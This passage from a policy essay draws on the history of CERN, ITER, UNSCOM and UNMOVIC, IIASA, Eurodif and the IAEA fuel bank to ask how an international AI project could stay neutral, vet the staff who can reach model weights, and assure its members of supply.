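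Dubna claims separate treatment on the legal ground that it is an intergovernmental organisation, which had 16 member states at the time, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. But the Council's 2022 resolution noted the institute's close ties to the Russian government. According to public records, Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget, and 93% of its employees are Russian. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told *Physics Today* that the institute cooperates with at least 78 Russian organisations under Western or Japanese sanctions for helping to supply the Russian military. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who opposed the break with Russia, values the Dubna link as an open channel. Other laboratories have gone further. KEK, Japan's main accelerator centre, signed a new cooperation agreement with Dubna in February 2026, according to the institute's newspaper,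 *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress* (2026).

### The contest over ITER's site

ITER grew out of a proposal Mikhail Gorbachev made to Ronald Reagan at their 1985 Geneva summit. The machine is meant to hold an extremely hot gas in a magnetic field and fuse hydrogen nuclei, releasing more energy than is used to heat the gas. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European states designed it together. The United States left in 1999 and returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined.

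By the end of 2003 two sites remained, Cadarache in Provence and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Ministers met near Washington that December and split evenly. China and Russia supported the European Union's bid for Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan. American officials defended Rokkasho on technical grounds, but many Europeans thought the United States was punishing France for opposing the invasion of Iraq earlier that year. The deadlock lasted eighteen months, during which the Europeans threatened to build the reactor without Japan.

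The Europeans and the Japanese agreed on what the losing side would receive before they agreed on who would host ITER. The host would pay about half of the construction cost. The other side would pay one of the small shares, but would receive a fifth of the staff posts, more of the manufacturing contracts than its payment would earn, and European support for its candidate as director-general. It would also get fusion research facilities on its own soil, with Europe paying about half of their cost. On 28 June 2005 ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache, and Kaname Ikeda, a Japanese diplomat, became the first director-general.

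The two sides could settle the matter this way because the host gained construction jobs, local contracts and some prestige, which Europe could match with other jobs, contracts and posts. Nobody thought that hosting the reactor would give France power over Japan. If Japan had believed that the host could one day use the machine to dictate terms to it, a fifth of the posts would have been poor compensation.

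### What each member gets from the ITER Agreement

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), printed in full in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out the members' rights. The agreement has seven parties: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Euratom is the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and Russia 9.1%, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026), which Mitk.am (2026) carried in Armenian. The other five members each have the same share as Russia.

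The members provide most of this as finished components. Each has a domestic agency that orders parts from its own industry and ships them to France. The money stays at home, and the member's engineers learn to build part of a fusion reactor. This also makes the members depend on one another, because money could not quickly replace a missing magnet.

Under the Agreement's annex on intellectual property, a member that invents something while building its parts must license it to all the others, free of charge and irrevocably, for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. Trade secrets that a company had before the project are better protected. ITER can use them to build and repair the machine, but a member that wants them for its own research programme may have to pay. No member has to transfer anything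 its export controls forbid, and all must use what they receive from the project only for peaceful purposes.

The ITER Council decides the most important matters by unanimity, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the admission of new members and the waiver of immunities. On other questions, members seek consensus and, if that fails, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions, with the details set in the Council's own rules. If votes followed the cost shares exactly, Europe could reach a majority with any one partner, and the United States, China and Russia together would hold only about 27%. Each of the three can tolerate being outvoted on routine business because it can veto the most important decisions.

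Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, any party except the host, Euratom, has been able to give notice to leave since late 2017, when the Agreement had been in force for ten years. A party that leaves still owes its contribution to the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is running, its share of the dismantling cost. Euratom must stay for the Agreement's full 35 years unless every party agrees to end it sooner.

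This clause addresses one fear among non-hosts, that the host might withdraw once the others have paid for the building. It does little about seizure, since a host that wanted the reactor for itself would have no reason to withdraw. The host also keeps other powers. France's nuclear safety laws apply on the site, and the Council cannot decide a safety matter without Europe's consent. In early 2022 the French regulator withheld approval for a key stage of assembly while it questioned ITER about welds and radiation shielding. When the experiments end, ITER must hand the facility over to France for dismantling.

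Inheriting a fusion reactor is a burden for the host because it contains a large amount of radioactive steel. If an AI project ended on the same terms, its host would inherit a working data centre and perhaps the models stored there.

### Why Russia kept its place at ITER

Russia has continued to take part in ITER through more than four years of full-scale war. It supplies parts of the vacuum vessel, gyrotrons (devices that heat the reactor's gas with powerful high-frequency waves), and one of the large ring-shaped magnets that shape and control the hot gas. An ITER spokesperson told Euronews that Russia takes part through its domestic agency and that all activities comply with legal requirements. The EU has excluded Russian state bodies from its other research programmes.

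One explanation is legal status. Russia belonged to ITER by treaty, whereas its agreement with CERN had an expiry date. This explains why CERN could act so easily, but legal status did not determine the outcome, because the CERN Council had the same kind of agreement with Dubna, with the same notice period, and chose to let it renew.

Full membership might not have saved Russia's place at CERN either. Under Article XIII of the Convention, two thirds of the member states can remove a member that fails to fulfil its obligations. Russia would have had a fair defence, since the Convention does not forbid members from invading a neighbour, but the states that wanted Russia out would have decided the case.

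The ITER Agreement has no such article. The ITER Council can use powers that the text does not list only by unanimous vote, so Russia could block its own expulsion. An amendment would also need Russia's ratification. General treaty law lets the other parties, if they all agree, end a treaty with a state that has seriously broken it. But the invasion did not obviously break the ITER Agreement, and China and India would have had to agree. This is a good explanation of why Russia still has its seat, and Euronews gives the same reason.

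It explains less well why Russia still does the work. A state can remain a member on paper while the others refuse its engineers visas, block its payments and turn back its shipments, and the EU could have done all this to Russia under its sanctions. European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) summarises the argument of Olena Lapenko, of the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group, that ITER has become a sanctions exception that benefits the aggressor. She adds that an international organisation's immunities weaken sanctions enforcement, and that some of the technology Russia can reach there has possible military uses. In her view, CERN's break with Russia shows that other institutions lack the will to act and use the law as an excuse.

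Lapenko is right that Europe chose to make the exception, but she underrates the legal difference. CERN only had to let an agreement expire, while Europe would have had to obstruct a treaty it had signed and could not leave.

Dependence on Russian parts probably influenced that choice. CERN also relied on Russian money, equipment and skill, but little enough that its partners could absorb the loss. The 50 million francs of Russian equipment equalled about 5% of the 911 million francs that CERN spent in 2008. Russia's share of ITER is 9.1% of the whole reactor, and much of it is parts that other members would have had to design and make from scratch. Europe, as the largest payer, would have borne much of the cost of the resulting delay.

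If Russia kept its place in ITER only because the project depends on its parts, its position should weaken as it delivers them. Russia shipped the big magnet in late 2022, and nearly four years later Europe had not tried to push it out. But Russia still has gyrotrons and other equipment to deliver, so this is weak evidence against that explanation. The test will be stronger once Russia has little left to supply.

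The membership of the two councils also matters. CERN's members are European states and Israel, and most of their governments were already imposing sanctions on Russia or supporting Ukraine, which has been an associate member of CERN since 2016. ITER's council includes China and India, which have not joined the sanctions, and any harsh step against Russia there would have opened a quarrel with them too. A great power that worries about isolation may gain as much from the presence of other unaligned members as from its own vote.

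Chatham House cites the suspension of Russia's observer status as an example of how CERN's structure protects it against the actions of individual states. The same event looks to Moscow like proof that a European organisation will act together when Europe's interests are at stake. Both readings are reasonable. A project's members may want the power to remove an aggressor, but a rival that might one day be called an aggressor will want to be sure that they can't remove it.

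The drafters of the ITER agreement settled this in the rival's favour. As a result, Europe must now build its most ambitious energy experiment with Russia, which it regards as a threat. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, visited the site in September 2026 and called fusion a key to Europe's energy independence.

### What publication does for neutrality

CERN's duty to publish probably did more for its standing with rivals than its voting rules or immunities. Rivals mainly fear that a project will give the other side something they cannot get themselves. When a laboratory publishes everything, outsiders learn the results at about the same time as members, so a spy finds little worth stealing and a host that seized the laboratory would gain only the hardware. Rivals can also check what is published by reading the papers and, where they have the equipment, repeating the experiments.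 The laboratory could still withhold results, but thousands of scientists from dozens of countries would struggle to keep an important one secret.

ITER's members must also publish their scientific results, but they may first wait a reasonable time to obtain patents. Fusion may become an industry, and governments that pay for the research want their companies to profit from it. The rules are still generous to a distrustful member, which keeps the licences it has received even if it withdraws or the project ends.

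Researchers at Russian institutes can still read what CERN publishes, but since November 2024 they have not been able to help design its experiments, so they miss the work at the machine that gives scientists much of their skill. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna, told *Physics Today* that local experiments are less interesting than those at CERN. He thinks young Russians may turn to China or use their abilities for military work.

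Even pure accelerator physics has some military value. In 360.ru's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие* (2026), a Dubna scientist explains that the institute's new accelerator complex also tests whether electronic components can withstand the radiation that spacecraft encounter. The CERN Council could ban military work in its own laboratory but could not control how visitors used the same skills at home.

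Particle physics suits open publication because its results are hard to use against anyone. Knowing the mass of the Higgs boson, which CERN's physicists discovered in 2012, does not help a government build a weapon. Repeating the discovery would require an accelerator of similar power, which no individual state has.

Publishing the weights of an advanced AI model would give away the capability itself. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so a published model would be useful to many governments, companies and criminals that could never have trained one.

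This is a problem for proposals to build a "CERN for AI". Chatham House notes that some tests of advanced models may require the ability to copy them, and that copies could spread before anyone had tested the models adequately. It suggests a joint institute might focus on safety research, some of which does not need the newest models. Such an institute could publish nearly everything, as CERN does, and a rival would have little reason to fear it. But the rival would still face the advanced models companies and governments were building elsewhere.

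An international AI project that built advanced models itself would have to keep the weights secret from the public, and a rival could no longer verify its neutrality by reading its papers. The project could share the weights with its members on ITER's terms, equally and irrevocably. But a member that later went to war would keep its copy, as Russia would keep its fusion licences if it left ITER.

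## UNSCOM and IIASA: staff lent by governments and accusations of spying

CERN and ITER can admit scientists from rival states because they hold few secrets worth stealing. An AI project that kept its weights secret would have to decide who could access them, and a rival state would want to know who chose and paid those people.

Accusations of spying damaged two earlier organisations. UNSCOM, a United Nations body, searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s with experts lent by governments, and American intelligence used its work for other purposes. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, was founded in 1972 to bring together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. It did no military research, but the American government decided to stop funding it amid talk of Soviet spies.

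### How UNSCOM got its staff

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, and assigned the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Other states could not buy Iraqi oil in the meantime.

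The IAEA had nuclear experts on its own payroll, but UNSCOM began with no staff and asked governments to lend it people. Most of them stayed on their governments' payrolls, according to the United Nations (2000) organisational plan for UNSCOM's successor.

Every deputy chairman of UNSCOM was an American. *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Duelfer and Sutterlin, 2000) records the memories of the last one, whom the State Department lent to UNSCOM in 1993. Washington offered several names to the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, who interviewed Duelfer and picked him. Duelfer was useful partly because he could tell Ekéus what American officials really wanted. Duelfer thought a strong American role was logical, since the United States had the most resources and knew the most about Iraq.

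UNSCOM inspectors flew into Iraq through Bahrain, where they were briefed at an office on an American base and reported back on the way out. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA for most of the 1990s, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the British investigation of the Iraq war, that he had not thought this a good idea. IAEA inspectors did not use the office.

In October 1997 Iraq complained that UNSCOM had too many "Anglo-Saxons" and barred its American inspectors. Russia's representative among UNSCOM's commissioners then proposed five deputy chairmen, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, but the commissioners did not agree.

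### What American intelligence did, and what Washington admitted

UNSCOM itself started the eavesdropping that later discredited it. The Iraqi security forces that hid banned weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former American Marine, asked Israeli intelligence for portable radio scanners. Ekéus approved the plan in 1996, and the inspectors sent their recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reposts the *Washington Post* report of 8 January 1999 that describes the operation.

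In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), its eavesdropping service. The United States passed on what it considered relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was getting everything it should, and some of its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans let them inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

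Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of withholding intelligence from UNSCOM. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the Americans had used the operation to learn about Saddam's security services. American officials first denied this, then confirmed the monitoring and admitted that the United States had kept some of the material. They argued that UNSCOM had asked for the help, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to guard its leader and its weapons. They also said the material was almost useless against the Iraqi government. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the press reports said it had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

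According to the *Post*, Secretary-General Kofi Annan had convincing evidence of the spying, but his spokesman said he had none. Ekéus's successor, the Australian Richard Butler, insisted that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody" (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Butler could say this honestly if he believed that UNSCOM had only ever looked for weapons, but UNSCOM had no control over how governments used the recordings once it had handed them over.

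A more damaging report followed on 2 March 1999. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with cameras, and from March 1996 a chain of radio relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman (1999), the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence officers who had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi army messages, which had little to do with banned weapons. At least two of the technicians worked for the clandestine service of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Their chief engineer told UNSCOM so little that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, an American colonel.

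Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Ekéus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians took the relay stations apart all the time and should have found the antennas. The White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA neither confirmed nor denied it, though in January a senior official had said that the United States put no agents of its own on UN teams. Blix told the inquiry in 2010 that some inspectors had certainly come from intelligence services and served both them and the UN, but that he did not know how often this happened. Ritter went further and wrote that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but CBS News noted that he did not prove everything he alleged.

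The officials who spoke to Gellman had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but they judged the intelligence so valuable, and discovery so unlikely, that they went ahead. The earlier inequality for seizure also describes this decision, with a secret tap in place of a police raid. Gellman's sources also said that Washington built its own channel because it did not want to rely on a multinational body that might stop working.

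The operation stayed secret for about three years, although there were clues. UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic whenever American spy planes flew over. If Gellman is right, an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed before UNSCOM did that the Americans were running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but the agency did not explain.

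### UNMOVIC: the same job with UN employees

The Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how inspections might resume. *Letter dated 27 March 1999* (Amorim, 1999) called for a "clear United Nations identity". It recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever it could and limit its use of staff that governments provided for free. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should receive none. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so the advice did not come only from UNSCOM's opponents.

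On 17 December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* put UNMOVIC's staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations (1999).

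Blix became UNMOVIC's chairman. Under his plan the UN would pay the staff, and unpaid experts from governments would need his express approval. Only Blix and one office would receive intelligence. He also moved the staging post from the American base in Bahrain to Cyprus. Passing intelligence back was banned, but Blix told the inquiry that his inspectors had probably let their informants know whether a tip proved right.

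By late 2002 UNMOVIC had 270 staff from 44 countries, including 27 from the United States, 13 from Britain, 22 from Russia and 25 from France, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002). The UN paid them all with money from Iraqi oil sales, but governments had put forward about half of them. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* is therefore only partly right to describe UNMOVIC's inspectors as independent recruits rather than loans from member states. The reform changed who paid the inspectors and whose orders they could follow more than it changed who chose them.

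When the Iraqi foreign minister asked for a guarantee that there would be no more spies, Blix refused to give one. He said the Iraqis would not have believed it anyway. He promised to filter out spies as best he could and to dismiss any he caught.

It is hard to tell whether the reform made Iraq trust the inspectors more. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years, mainly because the resolution did not promise a definite end to sanctions. Blix thought Iraq relented in September 2002 mainly because the United States was massing troops. Once inside, UNMOVIC inspected more than 230 sites in about two months, and Blix reported to the Council that it got into every site it asked for, promptly in all cases but one. The troop buildup could also explain this cooperation. The invasion of March 2003 ended the inspections.

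The change also lost much of UNSCOM's expertise. About two thirds of its professional staff had left by April 2000, and only a quarter of UNMOVIC's team in 2002 had served in UNSCOM. Negotiators had removed from the final draft of the resolution a passage expressly allowing UNMOVIC to hire UNSCOM's inspectors. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some Council members were pressing Blix not to assign experienced arms control staff, to placate Iraq. Ekéus, in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, called UNSCOM "arguably [the] most successful inspection regime in disarmament history" and regretted that the Council had dissolved it. He had built UNSCOM, but the record supports him in part, since UNSCOM found a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years.

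### IIASA: research that needed no clearances

IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, avoided secret work from the start. Its founders were McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Jermen Gvishiani, deputy head of the Soviet state committee for science and technology. Gvishiani wanted East Germany to join, but the United States did not recognise East Germany as a state. According to IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, the founders solved this problem by making the institute non-governmental. The National Academy of Sciences, a learned society, would represent the United States, although governments would still fund the institute.

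Representatives of the two superpowers and ten other countries signed the institute's charter in London in October 1972. Gvishiani chaired the governing council, and the American decision theorist Howard Raiffa was the first director. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study problems that span many fields, and the institute applied it to energy supply, the environment and health. Visiting scientists could take home a model of the world's energy needs without weakening any country's defences, so nobody had to investigate their loyalty.

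Even so, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that the first explanation Americans heard for the withdrawal of funds was that IIASA sheltered Soviet spies and leaked American technical secrets to the East. She found the charge laughable because the institute studied subjects like acid rain. But Meadows was a friend of the institute, and its openness does not prove that no Soviet intelligence officer ever worked there. An officer could have used a post near Vienna to meet Western scientists even if the research was harmless.

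The United States had contributed $2.3 million to IIASA, the same as the Soviet Union. Meadows writes that the Reagan administration cancelled the contribution early in Reagan's first term, took the National Academy out of the institute, and persuaded Britain to leave too. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, the government withdrew its money in 1983. The American Academy, a different learned society, then took over the membership and raised private funds to support it for the next decade. The White House stayed wary. According to the State Department's *NSC Review of NSF Grant* (1986), it asked in March 1986 to review any proposal by the National Science Foundation, the government's main research funder, to give IIASA money.

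American membership of IIASA survived because a learned society held the seat and the sum needed was small enough for private donors to raise. An AI project could also give its seats to learned societies, but it could not count on private donors to make up for a government's withdrawal, since that government might take away chips, electricity and export permits as well as money.

IIASA's choice of subjects would suit the joint safety institute that Chatham House suggested. But even open subjects carry some risk if the work needs powerful computers. In the 1980s Soviet scientists used an American supercomputer to model nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war. American intelligence officials feared that military specialists were posing as scholars to break codes and improve Soviet weapons, and in 1986 the Reagan administration sought new limits on Soviet access to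 such computers, according to the Pulitzer Center. A safety institute that lent its members a lot of compute would raise the same fear.

### What a security clearance certifies

A project that held the weights of advanced AI models would want some assurance that the people with access to them could be trusted. Governments use security clearances to protect their own secrets. Before granting a clearance, officials check a person's criminal record, debts, past jobs, and foreign relatives and contacts, and ask whether anyone could bribe or blackmail them. Higher clearances require deeper checks, often including interviews with people who know the candidate. Even cleared staff should see only the secrets their work requires. Allies often agree to recognise one another's clearances, and an alliance such as NATO relies on each member to clear its own nationals.

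No international body has the police files, tax records and local informants needed to run security clearances itself. A clearance also certifies a person's reliability to one state. American investigators could learn little about an engineer's life in Shanghai without Beijing's help, and Beijing's approval would show only that Beijing trusted the engineer.

If the project required clearances from the United States and its allies, it would exclude nearly all Chinese and Russian nationals, and their governments would reasonably conclude that the project belonged to the other side. If it required no clearances, the model weights would be easier to steal, because one dishonest employee with the right access might copy them. If it accepted each member's clearance of its own people, rival governments would all have staff they had approved inside the project, but each would assume that some of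 the other's staff were spies.

Ritter's case shows how a government's security judgement can determine who sees information inside an international body. When the Americans took over UNSCOM's radio intercepts, they let only Butler and Duelfer see the results. According to the *Post*, they excluded Ritter partly because he had married a Russian, and partly because the Justice Department was investigating claims that he had passed secrets to Israel. Ritter was an American citizen who had begun the operation, and a Russian inspector would have had no chance of access. In 2026, a government order cut off even an AI company's own foreign staff.

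CERN's rule of going by a scientist's employer would not help here, because a person's employer is a poor guide to whether they will copy a file.

### Choosing people whom both sides can accept

Direct employment has the best record, though a mixed one. Inspectors employed this way no longer depend for their salary and next promotion on a government with an interest in the work. Blix credited the IAEA's civil service tradition with keeping spies out, though he ran the agency and conceded that he could speak only for what he had known. A contract does not stop a determined intelligence service, because the technicians in Gellman's report could have signed UN contracts and hidden the same antennas. Direct employment also does not persuade everyone that an organization is neutral, as the 2016 survey of officials' views on the World Bank and the IMF showed.

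Nationality quotas would address Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM was Anglo-Saxon. UNMOVIC, with 40 Americans and Britons among 270 staff, was much less open to that charge. In 1997 Russia wanted a quota for UNSCOM's top posts, and IIASA had a version of one, with a Soviet chairman and an American director. Quotas may reassure a rival that the other side does not run the project, but they do not prevent theft and may even guarantee each great power a few places for its spies.

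Neither UNSCOM nor IIASA tried paired teams, in which two people from rival states must do a sensitive job together. The closest evidence is the dispute over the relay stations, whose equipment Iraqi technicians handled for years. Ekéus argued that this access made hidden antennas impossible, but if Gellman's sources were right, the Iraqis looked and failed to find them. Pairing can therefore help only if both partners know enough to recognise a trick. It suits simple acts, such as entering a server room or approving a copy of the weights, better than work on a large body of code, where an expert can hide something a colleague will miss.

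If several states vetted staff jointly, each great power could examine every candidate and reject some. For example, if three powers each independently rejected a fifth of the candidates, about 51% would pass (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Losing half might be acceptable if candidates were plentiful, but few people can build advanced AI models, and many of them are citizens of the powers doing the rejecting. Governments might also reject people for being too good at the job, as the pressure on Blix over experienced inspectors suggests. Limiting the number of rejections would reduce the damage. None of the bodies described here used joint vetting, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

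Compartmentalizing information limits how much any one thief or spy can take. UNMOVIC planned to share details of coming inspections only with people who needed them, because Iraq could have emptied a site after a leak. But compartments can also hide spying. The American engineer could keep his work secret from UNSCOM's own director of operations, and the American monopoly on the radio intercepts led UNSCOM officials to think that Washington was cheating them. Duelfer recalled that France and Russia felt threatened when UNSCOM kept some of its inspections secret from them.

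A compartment run by one state therefore gives its rivals a new reason for suspicion. An AI project could staff each compartment that handles weights with very few people, including nationals of rival powers. The United States and China would then have to agree on only a few dozen names, and the hundreds of other staff could work without clearances from either country.

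## Eurodif and the IAEA fuel bank: owning a share of a plant against being sure of its product

Most members of an international AI project would pay their share and expect to use the models, without ever sending anyone into the server rooms. Their main worry would be that the host might one day stop serving them. The nuclear industry has dealt with this worry since the 1960s under the name "assurance of supply", a customer's confidence that fuel will keep coming even if the supplier's government turns against the customer.

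Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. The same machines can enrich it to the roughly 3.5% that the most common power reactors need or to the roughly 93% usually used in bombs. Governments that fear the spread of bombs would therefore rather other countries bought enriched uranium than made it. Iran, which insists on making its own, often points to its experience as part-owner of the French company Eurodif.

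### What Iran bought

France and several other European countries founded Eurodif in 1973 to build one enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden left the next year, and its 10% share went to Iran, whose shah was planning a large nuclear power programme.

The judgment of France's highest civil court in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989) describes the contracts. France and Iran signed a broad cooperation agreement in 1974. On 23 February 1975 Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, a state body, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Under a separate agreement, Iran's atomic energy organisation would control 10% of Eurodif's capital and could take 10% of its uranium. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* dates the loan to 1974 and treats it as the source of Iran's right to uranium, but the court tied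 that right to the shares.

Iran held its 10% of Eurodif indirectly, through a 40% share of Sofidif, a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif. A report posted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* gives France 28% directly, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. France also owned the other 60% of Sofidif, which brought its total to 43%. According to Arms Control Today, Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

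This money bought no knowledge of how the plant worked. France alone held the technology for the porous barriers that separate the isotopes, and French staff ran the plant. ITER's members, by contrast, learn to build parts of the reactor and keep their licences if they leave.

### The break of 1979 and the frozen loan

Iran broke the contract first. In the months around the revolution, it stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended its payments. In June 1979 the new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no more enriched uranium. The plant began operating that year.

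Eurodif and Sofidif went to arbitration, as the contracts required, and claimed compensation. They also asked the Paris commercial court to freeze the money that the French Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran. The court's president agreed and provisionally set the frozen sum at 9 billion francs.

Iran spent most of the next decade trying to get the freeze lifted. In 1982 the Paris appeal court sided with Iran, reasoning that the money would become Iranian public funds once France repaid it, and that a foreign state's public funds are normally immune from seizure. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984, holding that a state can lose this immunity when it has put the money into a commercial venture and the claim arises from that venture. An appeal court in Versailles then kept the freeze in place, and in 1989 the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's last appeals. It also held that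 French judges could freeze assets during the arbitration, provided they did not decide the dispute itself.

The judges' legal reasoning was respectable, and Iran had walked out of its contracts. But the borrower was a French state body, the French state guaranteed the loan, and French judges decided that Iran should not yet have its money. The arbitration clause kept French courts from deciding the dispute itself, but it did not protect the loan in the meantime. A distrustful member of an AI project could therefore insist that its advance payments stay in a bank outside the host state until the project spends them.

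### The uranium France would not deliver

By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again. That July its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, went to Paris to complete a settlement. French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported that he asked for enriched uranium at the last moment and that his French counterpart did not sign.

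France held that the old contract had expired in 1990. The two governments settled the financial dispute at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, according to Arms Control Today. French firms also received compensation, partly through an export insurer. Iran kept its shares, but Eurodif never delivered any uranium to it.

According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran could still receive dividends through Sofidif until the United Nations Security Council put Iran's atomic energy organisation under sanctions. In February 2007 France began requiring government permission for payments to the organisation and refused it for the dividends, so Iran received nothing from its one-tenth share of the enrichment company.

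Arms Control Today reports that Iran cites the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it must control every stage of fuel production itself. This history is one-sided because it leaves out Iran's own cancellation, and if the French ministry's account is right, Iran gave up its claim to the uranium in the 1991 settlement. But Iran still held its shares when France refused its request for uranium, so it is right that owning part of a plant did not guarantee a supply from it.

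Eurodif's European partners fared better. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) concludes that the company gave them "irrevocable security of supply". But they were also France's allies and had not cancelled their contracts, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

### What the IAEA's experts concluded in 2005

That study, often known by its document number, INFCIRC/640, came from a group of experts whom Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, appointed in June 2004. He asked them whether countries could share sensitive nuclear plants instead of each building its own.

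The experts judged every scheme by whether it would assure supply and whether it would avoid helping anyone make a bomb. These two standards often conflict, most plainly in the choice of host. A plant gives no new ability to a country that already enriches uranium, so France, a nuclear weapon state, was a safe place for Eurodif. But customers may fear those same countries. The experts considered a "virtual" fuel bank, in which existing suppliers would promise to step in if another supplier cut off a customer, and noted that its uranium would sit in "precisely those countries that are trusted least" by the customers.

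The experts listed three kinds of host: a country that has the technology, a country that lacks it, and a site with special legal status where the host's jurisdiction is limited. A host without the technology might expel the foreign staff and run the plant for itself, a kind of seizure they called "breakout". A shared plant could also help conceal a secret national plant, because the host could attribute suspicious purchases and traces of enriched uranium to the shared one.

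The IAEA experts then compared Eurodif with Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up under the 1971 Treaty of Almelo. Eurodif's partners could use the plant's output but not inspect its technology. The experts thought this made Eurodif the better model for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they saw a drawback for the partners, who would have to rely on the host's confidential assessment of the options when the plant needed replacing. Eurodif also rested on French law alone, and the experts warned that without a treaty a state can change its law whenever it likes.

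Urenco's members shared their technology, and a committee of the three governments decided political matters such as who could buy, where plants would go and who could see the designs. An enrichment plant in Germany was politically sensitive in the early 1970s, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands and run by an international team. From 1993 the company concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and centrifuge research in Germany. The experts thought a member that left could keep its existing plant running but would find it hard to make new machines. A host can seize a plant on its soil, but the plant loses value over time because the host can't easily expand or improve it.

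Urenco later took a middle course and agreed to build plants in countries that would run its centrifuges without learning how to make them. Eurodif's plant used an older method that needed much more electricity. It was due to be replaced with Urenco centrifuges, so France would also depend on technology it did not fully control.

The experts doubted that fuel guarantees would persuade every country to give up enrichment. They gave four reasons, besides wanting a bomb, for a country to build its own plant: independence from foreign suppliers, past bad experiences, prestige and hoped-for industrial benefits, and the chance of producing more cheaply than others. A guarantee of supply addresses only the first two. Iran's complaint about Eurodif is an example of the second, but a perfect guarantee would not satisfy a government that also wanted prestige or the option of a weapon.

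### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The experts also described a physical fuel bank, a store of uranium that an international body would release to a country whose supplier had cut it off. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010. The agency's director general called the bank a "supply of last resort" at the signing of the agreement with the host country (IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*).

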